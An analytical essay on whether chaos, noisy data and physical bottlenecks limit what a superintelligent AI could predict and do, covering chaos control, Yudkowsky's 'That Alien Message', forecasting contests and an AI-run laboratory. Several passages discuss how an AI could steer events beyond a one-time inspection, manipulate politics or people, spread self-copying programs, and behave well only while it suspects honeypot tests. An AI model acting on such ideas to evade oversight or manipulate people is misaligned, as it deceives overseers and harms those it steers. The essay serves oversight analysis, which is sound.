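In The Latecomer's *fifty years of chaos*, the mathematician James Yorke, who helped name chaos theory, doubts that anyone can make meaningful predictions about civilisation more than ten years ahead. Nobody he knows foresaw the discovery of immense new reserves of natural gas, for example, yet he counts the switch from coal to gas as one of the great successes against global warming. He still thinks long-term planning is worthwhile, and emphasises correcting course and having a plan B.

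### Steering without a forecast

Yorke also helped show how much small corrections can do. Feedback control means steering a system by measuring it repeatedly and correcting each deviation, without a long-range forecast. A cyclist stays upright this way, even though she can't predict which way she will turn the handlebars ten seconds from now.

Ott, Grebogi and Yorke (1990), in *Controlling Chaos*, applied the idea to chaotic systems. Such a system typically passes close to many repeating cycles but does not stay on any of them, because even the smallest deviation grows. The controller chooses one of these cycles and waits until the system comes near it. Then it slightly changes a setting, such as a voltage, so that the system's next state leads back towards the cycle. It keeps making these corrections.

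Their example has two variables, but the arithmetic is easier with one. Take a number x between 0 and 1, and at each step replace it with

r × x × (1 − x)

Ecologists use the logistic map as a simple model of an insect population. If x is this year's population as a share of the largest possible one, next year's share is rx(1 − x), where r depends on how fast the insects breed. If r is 3.9, the population varies chaotically between about 0.1 and 0.975.

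One value of x in this range, exactly 1 − 1/3.9 or about 0.744, stays the same from year to year, but this fixed point is unstable. A small deviation d from it becomes about −1.9d the next year, so the error nearly doubles and switches sign each year while it is small. If x starts 0.005 too high, it will be nearly 0.01 too low after one year and about 0.018 too high after two. After seven years, x will be about 0.26.

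The controller can prevent this by changing r for one step. Near the fixed point, x × (1 − x) is about 0.19, so raising r raises the next x by about 0.19 times as much. The deviation of 0.005 would make the next x too low by 0.0095. To cancel this, the controller raises r by 0.0095/0.19, or about 0.05, from 3.9 to 3.95. The next x then misses the fixed point by only about 0.0002. At the following step, a change of about 0.002 in r brings x within a millionth of the fixed point.

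The controller used only the location of the fixed point, how deviations grow near it, and how r affects the next value. It predicted one step ahead and never calculated where the population would have been after seven steps without control. Heninger's claim about strategy is therefore true only in a weak sense, because a controller does have to predict something but may only have to predict the next moment.

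Ott and colleagues even consider chaos an advantage, because small adjustments can hold a chaotic system to any one of many different cycles and switch it between them. Equally small adjustments to a system that already repeats the same cycle would change that cycle only slightly. The controller also does not need the system's equations, because it can estimate the numbers it uses from past measurements.

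Experimenters soon did this with a magnetoelastic ribbon, a metal strip whose stiffness changes in a magnetic field, and switched it between two repeating motions at will. *The control of chaos* (Boccaletti, Grebogi and colleagues, 2000) lists later successes with lasers, electronic circuits, a chemical reaction and a rabbit's heart.

### What steering costs

The first drawback is that the controller has to wait before it can act. If it can change r by at most 0.05, it can act only when the population x is within about 0.005 of the fixed point, which happens by chance only about once in a hundred steps. In the two-variable example, Ott and colleagues' formula implies that making the largest permitted adjustment ten times smaller lengthens the average wait about fifteen times.

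Shinbrot, Ott and colleagues (1992) developed a way to use a system's sensitivity to send it towards a target much sooner than it would get there on its own. If the effect of a nudge doubles at each step, a nudge of a thousandth of the system's range can grow to the size of the whole range in ten steps. But to choose the right nudge, the controller has to forecast those ten steps, so the method works only within the prediction horizon.

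The controller also has to keep measuring. Suppose its measurements show only that x is somewhere in a small range. Each step makes that range 1.9 times as wide. One bit of information, the answer to a yes-or-no question, can halve it. To stop the range from growing, the controller needs at least log₂(1.9), or about 0.93, bits per step. This is a simple case of the data-rate theorem, which control theorists proved around 2000. If a system is unstable in several directions, the controller needs enough bits to offset the growth in all of them combined.

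A forecaster needs as much information as a controller but needs all of it at the start. If an error grows 1.9-fold at each of a hundred steps, predicting x at the end requires about 93 extra bits of precision in the first measurement, or 28 more decimal digits, which no instrument could provide. A controller can receive the same 93 bits over the hundred steps, less than one bit per step, so it can steer x even though forecasting x that far ahead is hopeless.

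Changing the system can reduce this minimum, although more intelligence cannot. A pendulum will balance upside down if its pivot vibrates up and down fast enough, even if nobody measures its position. The vibration makes the upright position stable, so small deviations no longer grow. An AI that could redesign its surroundings in this way would not have to keep correcting them.

Coarse measurements do limited harm if new ones arrive at every step. In the insect example, if each reading is wrong by up to 0.001, x stays within about 0.002 of the fixed point, because each error has only one step to grow before the next correction.

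Acting on a late measurement can be worse than doing nothing. If the controller applies the same rule to a reading that is one step old, it will push x the wrong way, because the deviation has changed sides since then. The deviation then grows about 2.6-fold per step, compared with 1.9-fold if the controller does nothing. *History-dependent control of unstable periodic orbits* (Alsing, Gavrielides and Kovanis, 1994) addresses this problem for systems that change as fast as the controller can respond, or faster. Its controller calculates each correction one or more cycles ahead. This gives errors in the reading longer to grow, so with enough delay the prediction horizon becomes a limit again.

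If the readings stop when x is 0.0002 from the fixed point, the controller has about five steps before x is more than 0.005 away, too far for a permitted change in r to bring it back. The controller then has to wait until x happens to return. Random disturbances can also push x out of range. When Ott and colleagues added noise to their example and ran it for 1,500 steps, the system stayed near the fixed point most of the time but occasionally escaped, less often when there was less noise.

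A controller that reacts quickly can work with less foresight and less force. The commenter on the pinball post gives the example of a fusion reactor, in which magnetic fields hold extremely hot gas in place. The gas is turbulent and would escape within milliseconds, but fairly simple controllers can contain it because they react so quickly. A slower controller would need better forecasts or more powerful magnets.

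### From a metal ribbon to the weather

Most of these successes involve small systems that experimenters can measure well and adjust directly. In 2000, Boccaletti and colleagues still considered it an open question how to control patterns in systems that extend through space, such as turbulent fluids. The atmosphere is a much larger system of that kind, and it is unstable in many directions at once, so a controller would need many measurements and many ways to act on them.

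Waiting for the weather to come close to the desired state on its own would not work either. The insect population comes near its fixed point about once in a hundred steps, but in 1994 the meteorologist Huug van den Dool estimated that it would take about 10^30 years to find two weather patterns over the whole Northern Hemisphere that match to within measurement error. Anyone who wanted to control the weather would have to keep pushing it towards the desired state.

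AI Impacts says people can still partly control the weather, for instance by seeding clouds to make them rain, but they would have to change the inputs daily as uncertainties grew. Such control is far from choosing a hurricane's path. A superintelligence might do much better, but it would need instruments and equipment on a scale nobody has built.

A society is different again, because other people and institutions are also trying to steer it. Suppose an AI tries to change a country's politics through a long series of small effects, beginning with one rumour. Journalists, officials and rival parties respond to what they see, and may cancel the effect without knowing where it came from. They do not have to be as clever as the AI if they can measure and correct more often than it can. But these responses also make societies more predictable in some respects. Yorke notes that good forecasters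 can assign useful probabilities to large events, and he thinks a foreign coup may be easier to predict than the weather.

Individual people are harder to classify. According to AI Impacts' *Chaos in Humans* (2023), a controller must be able to send signals of the same kind as the disturbances that chaos amplifies, and send them faster than errors grow. If uncertainty in a brain grew from the scale of atoms, the controller would have to make atom-sized corrections inside the skull more than once a second. AI Impacts concludes that nobody can completely control a brain.

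The first condition seems too strict. The controller in the insect example changes how fast the insects breed, which can cancel a deviation whether a cold night or a hungry bird caused it, as long as the controller detects the deviation while it is still small enough to correct. AI Impacts also accepts that some level of the brain may average out the noise below it. The important uncertainties would then come from the person's surroundings, which somebody else might control.

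The neurons that first process smells in a rabbit's brain normally fire chaotically, but they fire in a regular pattern when the rabbit smells something it has learned to recognise. An outside signal can therefore make a chaotic group of neurons fire regularly. This is a long way from controlling a decision, but a manipulator who only wants someone to sign a contract does not need to control every neuron.

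### What the first step can tell an inspector

Feedback makes it harder to judge a plan from its first step. The controller in the insect example could accurately list only the first of its next fifty adjustments, because the others depend on disturbances that have not happened yet. If an AI steers this way, its overseers cannot predict its later steps from its first output, even if they have all the information it has.

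People can still learn a great deal about the controller if they can read its rule, which is to change r by about ten times the deviation whenever x is close enough to the fixed point. Anyone who knows this rule can predict how the controller will respond to any reading and that it will usually keep x near 0.744, though not the particular adjustments it will make. So if an AI hands over a simple controller and has no further role, people may be able to check it. But if the AI itself will choose the later steps, the rule is whatever goes on inside the AI, and the AI's first output may show very little of that.

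An inspector also can't learn much from the size of each step. In the insect example, changing r by little more than one per cent determines whether the population stays steady or goes back to varying over nearly its whole range. An inspector who approved every small intervention in a chaotic system could therefore miss the ones with the largest effects.

Yudkowsky's supporters can therefore claim that chaos does not stop an AI from pursuing a goal, and that feedback gives people another reason to distrust a one-time inspection. Supporters of the limits view can answer that an AI usually cannot steer a chaotic system past its prediction horizon with a single message. It has to keep observing and acting, which gives people more chances to notice and intervene. One commenter on AI Impacts' investigation concluded that if an AI could influence someone only by continually adjusting what it told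 him, a retreat in the countryside might be enough to free him.

An AI could avoid the need to stay in contact by sending out something that makes its own corrections, such as a program that copies itself and adapts to new computers. However, the rule the program follows would be part of the AI's output, so people could at least try to inspect it, though it is disputed whether they could understand it.

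Those who hold the checking view can reply that people can inspect each correction before it takes effect. This is practical only if the system changes slowly enough. Small errors in a weather forecast take about a day to double, so a reviewer who needs an hour for each correction could keep up. In a fusion reactor, the gas would escape before the reviewer had read the first correction. For fast systems, people would have to approve the controller in advance or use another machine to supervise it.

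More chances to intervene also do not help if nobody checks in time, as happened with the attack on Hugging Face. The information an AI needs to steer a system may be easy to overlook, since less than one bit per step is enough in the insect example. But a system that is harder to steer would require more information, and physical actions may be easier to see than messages.

Even people who notice a problem may not be able to stop the AI safely. Some fighter aircraft are unstable by design, and a computer keeps them flying by correcting them many times a second. A pilot who distrusted the computer could not safely turn it off in flight. People would have the same problem if they let an AI run a power grid that needed the AI's constant corrections to keep working.

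## What can be learned from incomplete and faulty inputs

A controller can only correct errors that appear in its readings, and the readings may be wrong. An AI knows the world through cameras, instruments and what people have written, all of which can be incomplete, noisy or false. People disagree about how far better reasoning can make up for these faults. If it can make up for nearly all of them, an AI could learn things its overseers never meant to tell it; otherwise, the AI will share many of their blind spots.

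### Four million bits from the stars

Yudkowsky made the best-known case for better reasoning in *That Alien Message* (2008), part short story and part essay. In the story, the average IQ is 140 and scientists as able as Einstein are common. One night the stars begin to brighten or dim, one star each second, timed so that only people on Earth see a regular rhythm. Astronomers record each change as one bit. After a month and a half they have 4,194,304 bits, and the flickering stops for ten years.

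People work out that the bits may form a picture, a flat projection of objects in five-dimensional space. To test their theories, they show bright students only the first 32 rows and see how well the students' models predict the other 224. A second picture arrives ten years later. It fits the five-dimensional theory and contradicts the main rival, and a third picture corrects the theory of how the objects move. Much later, people work out the senders' psychology, talk their way onto the senders' internet and take over their world. This takes half a billion years on Earth but only three of the senders' days.

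The moral is that real scientists, Einstein included, use very little of the information in what they see. Yudkowsky then writes that a superintelligence with a webcam would think of general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, by the third frame of a falling apple, though it would be "perhaps not the dominant hypothesis". (Two frames give the apple's speed, and a third shows that the speed is changing.) He makes the general point again in item 1 of his 2022 list, writing that things much smarter than people could learn from less evidence than people need, and that the theoretical limits on this "seem very high". MIRI's revised version of the list keeps this point.

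The scientists in the story have some advantages that an AI might lack. Every bit they receive is correct, and the senders are not trying to fool them. They also take over only after reading some of the aliens' physics papers. They learn far more from these papers than the aliens had, but they still need the aliens' experiments.

### How much one answer can rule out

Yudkowsky accepts that there is a limit to what anyone can deduce from a given amount of data. Suppose an AI asks a yes-or-no question, and each of its hypotheses definitely predicts one answer or the other. If it gives "yes" a probability p, then a yes rules out hypotheses with a combined probability of 1 − p, and a no rules out hypotheses with a combined probability of p. On average, the answer rules out

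p × (1 − p) + (1 − p) × p = 2p(1 − p)

On average, a yes-or-no answer eliminates at most half of the probability, and it reaches half only when the two answers are equally likely. Item 1's claim that each bit can eliminate at most half is slightly wrong, because a surprising answer can eliminate much more. For example, a yes that had a 1 per cent chance eliminates 99 per cent. The 2008 essay correctly says only that nobody can expect to eliminate more than half.

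Halving adds up quickly. Twenty correct answers to well-chosen questions can single out one of 2^20, or about a million, equally likely hypotheses.

Real readings contain errors. If each one is wrong with probability e, independently of the others, a standard result in information theory says that it carries at most

1 + e × log₂(e) + (1 − e) × log₂(1 − e)

bits. When 10 per cent of readings are wrong, this comes to about 0.53 bits. Twenty such readings carry about 10.6 bits between them, which is enough to single out one of about 1,600 hypotheses at best. (Even that is optimistic, since approaching the limit takes long runs of readings and cleverly designed questions.) To get back to one in a million, the AI would need at least 38 readings.

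A 10 per cent error rate removes nearly half the information from the AI's readings, but the AI can recover the loss by taking about twice as many. Random noise is therefore a fairly weak defence against an AI that can keep collecting data. It protects people completely only if half the readings are wrong, because they are then no better than coin flips.

### Errors that repetition does not remove

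The simplest way for an AI to deal with random errors is to ask the same question several times and go with the majority. If each answer has a 10 per cent chance of being wrong, the chance of error falls to 2.8 per cent with three answers and 0.9 per cent with five. But this works only if the errors are independent. If one loose wire causes all of them, five matching answers are no more reliable than one.

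If a kitchen scale reads 5 grams too high on average, and its readings also vary at random by about 10 grams, the random error in the average is about 1 gram after 100 weighings of the same object and about a tenth of a gram after 10,000. The average is then almost exactly 5 grams too high. Someone who does not know about the fault will be far more confident in the wrong weight than after a single weighing.

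Finding the fault in a scale requires a different kind of evidence, such as an object of known weight or a scale from another maker. Better reasoning can help, because a careful reasoner compares sources and notices when they disagree, but it cannot help if every source has the same bias.

Deliberate falsehoods are harder still to learn from. If a listener knows that someone always lies, they can reverse every answer and learn as much as they would from someone who is always honest. A liar who tells the truth about everything that is easy to check and lies once, about something important, is more dangerous, because every honest answer makes the lie more believable.

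People who control what an AI sees could mislead it, but a lie has to fit with everything else the AI knows. An AI that had read most of the internet would be very hard to convince that France does not exist. Misleading it about whether anyone is watching a particular computer tonight would be much easier, since hardly any other record depends on the answer.

### The apple and the webcam

In 2023 a computational physicist who writes as titotal published *Could a superintelligence deduce general relativity from a falling apple?*, a reply to Yudkowsky's remark about the webcam. Titotal accepts that an AI would learn a great deal from the first few images. For example, if the apple turns slightly between two frames, the patches near its centre move further than the ones near its edge. From this the AI could guess that it is seeing a solid, three-dimensional object.

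After that, the amount the AI learns from each new frame falls quickly. By the twentieth frame it is fairly sure that the apple accelerates at a constant rate, so frame 21 adds little. More pixels may not help either. For example, a 400-megapixel camera in a dark room with its lens cap on records hardly more than a cheap one.

The larger problem is that many theories fit the same few frames. In Newton's theory, all masses attract each other, but the attraction between two apples falling side by side is too weak to see. If the apples weigh 100 grams each and are half a metre apart, it would move each of them by only about a billionth of a metre in ten seconds. (The essay's figure is about ten times smaller, apparently because it leaves out a division by the apple's mass.) A gentle breeze pushes on an apple several billion times harder. Taken alone, the lack of visible movement between the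 apples is evidence against Newton's theory, even though they do attract each other.

titotal argues that averaging over a huge number of videos might not remove the effect of the breeze, because wind is not perfectly random and two apples side by side may change the flow of air so that it pushes them very slightly together. If so, the AI would have the problem of the kitchen scale, because more videos would let it measure the combined effect of wind and gravity more precisely but not separate the two. When Henry Cavendish measured the attraction between lead balls in 1798, he built special equipment with balls of about 160 kg and enclosed it to keep out draughts, and nobody produces data like his by accident.

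Without such an experiment, the AI could explain the fall in other ways. The ground might pull on everything equally, or the camera might be on an accelerating spaceship. To arrive at Newton's explanation, the AI would have to suppose that something about 10^25 times as heavy as the apple was just out of view. General relativity is even harder to support from the video. The classic evidence for it includes a discrepancy of about a hundredth of a degree per century in Mercury's orbit, which took very careful astronomy to detect.

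The spaceship example resembles the idea Einstein began from, that a person in a closed room cannot tell steady acceleration from gravity. An AI that took the spaceship explanation seriously would already have one of the main ideas behind general relativity, but it still could not learn from the apple whether the theory was true.

Defenders of the webcam claim point out that Yudkowsky only said the AI would consider general relativity. The theory's equations are short, and a mind that knew all the relevant mathematics might list them early among the simple possibilities. Critics reply that the AI must also explain the camera, the planet and the apple, which take far more information to describe than the law of gravity. An ideal reasoner might then prefer a worse law of physics if it allowed a simpler account of the camera.

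Yudkowsky is probably right on the narrow point of inventing hypotheses, since that mostly takes mathematics. But titotal has the better argument about usable knowledge, because an engineer with a thousand theories of gravity and no reason to prefer one cannot use them to aim a rocket.

Early attempts to support the claim with a real program were unconvincing. In the LessWrong discussion *Minds that make optimal use of small amounts of sensory data*, readers considered a program that had found physical laws in measurements. One objected that the program's makers had told it to look for quantities that stay constant, and had chosen a situation where that approach works. A commenter who is evidently Yudkowsky agreed that the result did not support what he had written, and called it "5% intelligence and 95% rigged demo".

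### When the data are enough but the computer is not

The limit of one half per bit assumes that the AI has already worked out what each hypothesis predicts. Yudkowsky's ideal is Solomonoff induction, a method that considers every hypothesis a computer program could express, gives shorter programs more weight, and drops those that conflict with the data. It requires infinite computing power. In *That Alien Message* he says he would bet, though not at extreme odds, that no superintelligence will ever come remotely close to using its data that efficiently.

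Working out the consequences of even one well-understood hypothesis can take too much computation. Physicists know the equation that governs the electrons in a crystal of salt. But storing the exact quantum state of 28 of those electrons, on a grid with only ten points in each direction, would take 10^84 numbers, more than there are atoms in the observable universe. Physicists therefore use approximations, some of which get important properties of materials wrong by a factor of two.

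Stephen Wolfram thinks that some systems allow no full shortcut, as he writes in *Can AI Solve Science?*. But he also says, in *What If We Had Bigger Brains?*, that every such system contains infinitely many "pockets of computational reducibility" where shortcuts work, and that brains rely on these pockets. So his view leaves open how many useful shortcuts people have missed.

Protein folding is a warning against assuming that a hard prediction problem has no shortcuts left. According to MIRI's revised list, critics used to ask how even a superintelligence could predict the shapes of proteins without planet-sized computers, and this objection has become less common since AlphaFold 2. That neural network, from DeepMind, predicts many of those shapes well on ordinary hardware, without simulating how the atoms move. But AlphaFold learned from more than 100,000 structures that laboratories had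 already measured, so better reasoning still needed a great deal of good data.

### Facts that nobody has recorded

titotal readily admits that no real AGI would be as constrained as one that sees only a few frames. Any AI that can read a physics textbook does not have to work out gravity from an apple. The useful question is therefore what an AI could learn from everything that people have already written and measured.

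A superintelligent AI could probably learn a lot from the existing scientific literature, because nobody has read more than a tiny part of it. In 1986 the information scientist Don Swanson noticed two groups of medical papers that hardly ever cited each other. One reported that fish oil makes blood flow more easily, and the other that people with Raynaud's syndrome, which cuts off blood to the fingers, have unusually thick blood. He proposed fish oil as a treatment, and a small clinical trial later gave the idea some support. An AI could search for such connections across all of science, but like Swanson's proposal, its ideas would remain guesses until they were tested, which takes time.

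Some facts are in no record at all. Suppose a bank manager picks a four-digit code for a safe by rolling dice and never writes it down. No amount of reading will give an AI a better chance than one in 10,000. *That Alien Message* concedes as much, since a bit tells you nothing about a quantity with which it has no correlation. When the essay first appeared, a reader on the blog Overcoming Bias applied this to the webcam. A video of a falling rock seems just as likely to come from any number of alien species as from humans, so an AI could not use it to work out human psychology. (The reader added that he would not try the experiment.)

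But it is hard to be sure that nothing an AI sees is correlated with a secret. If a photograph of the safe shows four worn keys, only 24 possible codes are left. The AI might also phone the manager and pretend to be from head office. Defenders of Yudkowsky's view argue that, in security generally, a proof that the AI cannot work something out in one way only means that it has to try another. This is a fair warning to anyone who relies on secrecy, but it does not show that another way always exists.

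### Predicting people and events

The best-known test of prediction from a fixed set of social data is the Fragile Families Challenge, which the sociologist Matthew Salganik and colleagues reported in 2020. They gave 160 teams of researchers data on more than 4,000 American families, with almost 13,000 variables covering each child's life from birth to age nine. The teams had to predict six outcomes at age 15, including school grades and whether the family had been evicted.

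The best entries from the 160 teams scored about 0.2 for grades and material hardship and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes, on a scale where 0 means doing no better than guessing the average for everyone and 1 means perfect prediction. A simple model with four variables did almost as well. The size of the errors depended much more on which family a team was predicting than on which method it used. This suggests that most of the missing information was not in the data, or at least not in a form that a few thousand examples could reveal, though a much better reasoner might have found more.

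AI systems have since become much better at forecasting public events. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute reported, in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, that it found no statistically significant difference in accuracy between several AI systems and superforecasters, people with exceptional records in forecasting tournaments. The top system, from the company Cassi AI, ranked above the superforecasters on questions taken from prediction platforms, which more often require judgement about one-off events.

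On 5 September an AI won the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal forecasting contest on topics such as the price of oil and the spread of an outbreak. According to the Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, other AIs came second and fifth. The winning bot's developer said he spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on it. However, the people who enter are not necessarily the best forecasters in the world.

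*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) describes a more direct match between ten professional forecasters and a team of the ten best bots. The professionals were ahead by 0.26 points per question, which could easily be chance (p = 0.935), though four of them did better than every individual bot. In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals had been ahead by about 20 points.

Good Judgment, a company that sells forecasts by superforecasters, disputes the claim of parity. It objects in *Not So Fast* that ForecastBench compares the newest AIs with human forecasts from 2024. The superforecasters it surveyed for *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* added that many of the questions reward access to data more than judgement, and that if enough systems take the test, one will eventually pass by luck. The company has an obvious interest in the matter, but its objection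 about the 2024 forecasts is sound, and the Forecasting Research Institute lists it among its own caveats. Wilson's result avoids this problem because the people and the bots forecast in the same season.

*Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), an essay on the blog Telling the Future, argues that AIs' judgement is generally worse than ours and that their main advantage is the amount they can read. One agent, built by Preseen, a company the essay's author works with, interpreted election results in Amharic from Ethiopian government files and followed Vatican newsletters to predict the Pope's travels. In half an hour, an AI can do research that would take him a week. If he is right, the AIs caught up mainly by collecting more evidence, and only partly in the way Yudkowsky claimed, by learning more from each piece.

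The differences between human forecasters give some support to Yudkowsky's claim. A 2015 study by the psychologist Barbara Mellers and colleagues, described in the Hindustan Times, found that superforecasters could tell which events would happen as reliably 300 days ahead as ordinary forecasters could 60 days ahead. Both groups could read the same news. Some of the difference may have come from effort, but better reasoning probably extended the superforecasters' range considerably. Nobody knows how much further better reasoning could extend it. The best human level, which the AIs have reached, may be the limit of what the available evidence allows, or the AIs may go on to surpass it.

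These contests also test only whether an AI can predict what will happen, while a planner most needs to know what would happen if it took a certain action. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that when the Forecasting Research Institute tested such conditional questions about a year earlier, the AIs did significantly worse on them. Researchers there are now using Freeciv, a strategy game in which they can reload a saved position, change one thing and see the effect. Forecasts over many years are also largely untested. An AI could therefore match the best human forecasters in these contests and still be poor at predicting the consequences of its own actions.

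### What an AI's mistakes mean for its overseers

When an AI acts on a false belief, its output has consequences that neither it nor its overseers intended. Suppose a well-meaning AI designs a city's flood defences from a survey that records one embankment as a metre higher than it is. In the next big flood, water will come over that embankment first. Engineers who check the plan against the same survey will miss the error, and they will catch it only if somebody measures the embankment.

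This is a problem for any scheme in which one AI checks another. If both learn from the same data, as Christiano proposes, they share every error in it, so their agreement doesn't show that the data is correct.

Poor data therefore do not make an AI's output easier to judge. They add accidents to the dangers that Yudkowsky describes.

Mistakes cause trouble for an AI with a hidden plan. Suppose the plan has twenty steps, and each relies on a fact that the AI has a 90 per cent chance of getting right. If the errors are independent and any one would ruin the plan, it has a 12 per cent chance of working. At 99 per cent accuracy, the chance rises to 82 per cent. A careful AI would choose a plan with fewer steps, or one that can survive a few errors. But if it wrongly believes that nobody is reading a certain log, its overseers may discover the plan before the AI can do any harm.

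Humans can also plant false information. For instance, they could let the AI find a fake password for a computer that has nothing to do with its task. If the AI tries to log in, they learn something about its aims that its designs could not have shown them. Humans have a rare advantage here, because they know which record is false and the AI does not.

A superintelligence would expect such traps, and might behave well whenever it could not rule one out. That would protect people for as long as its doubts lasted. But people could then learn little from years of good behaviour about what the AI would do once it was sure nobody was testing it.

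## Whether physical work slows an AI down and exposes it

An AI that needs a fact nobody has recorded must measure something, and to build anything it needs materials and machines. A physical bottleneck is a step whose speed depends on matter, machines or people rather than on thinking, such as growing cells. Bottlenecks might protect people by slowing an AI down, and they might also make its plans visible. These are separate claims, because a process can be slow and hidden, like wine ageing in a locked cellar, or fast and visible, like a firework. Slowness or visibility helps people only if they notice what the AI is doing, understand it and can stop it in time.

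### What more intelligence cannot hurry

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, gave a careful account of these limits in *Machines of Loving Grace*, an essay of October 2024 about the good that AI could do. He imagines millions of copies of an AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and works 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. An air force that has run out of planes gains little by hiring more pilots. Amodei thinks a world with plenty of intelligence would likewise run short of other things, and he names five limiting factors:

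- **Speed of the outside world.** Cells and animals do not grow faster for a clever experimenter, and many experiments have to wait for the results of earlier ones.
- **Need for data.** Particle physicists have many theories but too few measurements to choose between them. Amodei doubts that superintelligence would help them much, except by getting a bigger accelerator built sooner.
- **Intrinsic complexity.** Some systems are too chaotic or tangled for anyone to predict far ahead.
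- **Constraints from humans.** Laws, habits and governments slow down even technologies that work.
- **Physical laws.** Nothing travels faster than light, for example, and a chip has room for only so many transistors.

He expects AI to find ways round many of these limits over time. For instance, biologists might learn from cells in a dish what they now have to learn from live animals. He guesses that AI could produce 50 to 100 years of progress in biology in 5 to 10 years. He argues that perhaps one major discovery a year drives more than half of the progress in biology, and that the same few people often make these discoveries, which suggests that they depend more on skill than on luck. Some also came much later than they could have. Biologists had known about CRISPR, a bacterial defence against viruses, since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise that they could use it to edit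 genes.

Amodei is very sceptical that AI could produce 100 years of progress in a single year, because experiments take time and scientists have to repeat the cycle of testing and learning. Yet he is open to 1,000 years of progress in 5 to 10 years, which is at least as fast on average. The two views are compatible because extra laboratories let scientists run more experiments at once, even though a one-year experiment still takes a year.

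Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, argue in their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) that AI will transform the economy over decades, because people must turn new methods into useful products and then learn to work with them. They think safety concerns and regulation slow the process most where mistakes do serious harm. A program for predicting sepsis, for example, did well in its developer's tests but missed two thirds of the cases in hospitals.

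Organisations also change slowly. Electricity did little for measured productivity for nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central power station, because factory owners had to redesign their factories around it. Narayanan and Kapoor add that much of what organisations know has never been written down, and that privacy keeps other information from AI developers. Societies also will not allow new drugs or economic policies to be tested rapidly on people.

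Another limit they describe is that an AI cannot safely learn by trial and error where mistakes have serious consequences and nobody has a good simulation. They compare self-driving cars with AlphaZero, a program that learned chess and Go by playing against itself. The cars improved through a similar cycle of practice and correction, but over more than two decades instead of a few hours. Yudkowsky uses AlphaZero to support the opposite conclusion. In item 1 of his list, he says it surpassed everything people knew about Go after about a day, so nobody should expect AI to learn at a human pace.

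Both are right about their own examples. A computer can simulate Go perfectly, so AlphaZero could lose any number of games without harming anyone, whereas a mistake on the road can kill somebody. The dispute therefore depends partly on how much of chemistry and engineering a computer can simulate accurately enough for an AI to learn from the simulation.

Several of these limits would not hold back a hostile AI. Amodei says the constraints from humans apply to an aligned AI, which would not want to break laws or hurt people. An AI that ignored the law would not wait for a drug licence or for managers to reorganise their factories, but it would still have to wait for cells to grow and would lack skills that nobody had written down. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore give good reasons to expect AI to spread slowly through the economy, but weaker reasons to expect a hostile AI to act slowly.

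Amodei's estimate also has critics on both sides. A response on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, *Dario Amodei on AI and the optimistic scenario* (2024), predicts slower progress because human imperfections and institutions are more of an obstacle than Amodei thinks. A participant in a LessWrong discussion of the essay, *Dario Amodei — Machines of Loving Grace*, asked how anyone could be confident that there was no way to speed up or avoid most of the bottlenecks. The LessWrong criticism matters more for safety, because a hostile AI would need only one way around the bottlenecks.

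### How much waiting thought can replace

Suppose a project spends 60 per cent of its time waiting for experiments and 40 per cent on thinking. If an AI thinks s times as fast and its better designs cut the waiting to 1/k of what it was, the whole project becomes faster by a factor of

1 / (0.4/s + 0.6/k)

If thinking takes no time but the experiments stay the same, the speedup is 1/0.6, or about 1.67 times, and a ten-year project still takes six years. If the AI also needs only a tenth of the experiments, the speedup is 1/0.06, or about 17 times, and the project takes a little over seven months.

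Once an AI thinks quickly, any further speedup depends almost entirely on how many experiments it can skip. If the experiments don't change, making it think 100 times as fast as a person instead of 10 times raises the overall speedup only from 1.56 to 1.66. Thinking ten times as fast and cutting the time spent waiting for experiments to a tenth gives Amodei's tenfold gain. A hundredfold gain would require cutting the waiting to a sixtieth, even if thinking took no time.

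The 60 per cent figure is only an illustration, and the calculation assumes that experiments run one after another. If each takes a week, testing 1,000 recipes one at a time takes about 19 years, but a laboratory with enough equipment could test them all in the same week. Money and robots can eliminate much of the waiting without extra intelligence, but they cannot help when each experiment depends on the result of the last. An AI can reduce the number of experiments that must run in sequence by choosing better ones, learning more from each, or predicting some of the results. The main disagreement is about how many it can eliminate this way.

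Skipping experiments makes an AI's work harder to oversee, because experiments are also how people find out what a design does. A team that runs ten rounds of experiments has ten chances to notice something odd. If the AI's reasoning replaces nine of those rounds, the project finishes much sooner, but the team has only one round of results to inspect. People could insist on tests that the AI says it doesn't need, but they would lose much of the speed that made the AI attractive.

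### Laboratory work in 2026

OpenAI reported one of the best tests so far in *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (February 2026). It connected GPT-5 to a laboratory at the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks, where software-controlled robots run experiments. GPT-5 had to find a cheaper way to make a protein without growing living cells, using a method that mixes the protein-making machinery of broken-open cells with DNA and many other ingredients. GPT-5 designed a batch of recipes, the robots tested them, and GPT-5 used the results to design the next batch.

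Over six rounds, the system tested more than 36,000 recipes. According to SynBioBeta, the cost of the protein fell about 40 per cent, from $698 to $422 a gram. The technical paper, *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, reports that each litre of the mixture also produced 27 per cent more protein.

Once GPT-5 had a computer, a web browser and the relevant research papers, it set the cost record within two months and three rounds of experiments. OpenAI says many of GPT-5's recipes beat the previous best in small-volume tests as soon as it had these tools. This is good evidence that reading and analysis can replace some experiments. However, the published results do not compare GPT-5 with human scientists using the same robots, so they do not show how many rounds it saved. Some of the improvement probably came from testing about 6,000 recipes in each round, which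 few human teams could do by hand.

R&D World reports that the experiments took six months, or about a month per round. Scientists can usually measure the result of such a reaction on the same day, so most of each month must have gone to other work. The robots had to fill nearly a hundred plates each round, and people still had to handle the ingredients and improve the procedures. This supports Amodei's point that physical work takes much longer than thinking. It also suggests that better equipment could remove much of the delay, since the chemistry was quick.

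Protein-making is also an easy case, because the system had one clear number to improve and could measure it quickly. OpenAI warns that it has shown the result for only one protein and one version of the method. A drug that might cause harm after ten years would be much harder to improve this way, because each round could take that long.

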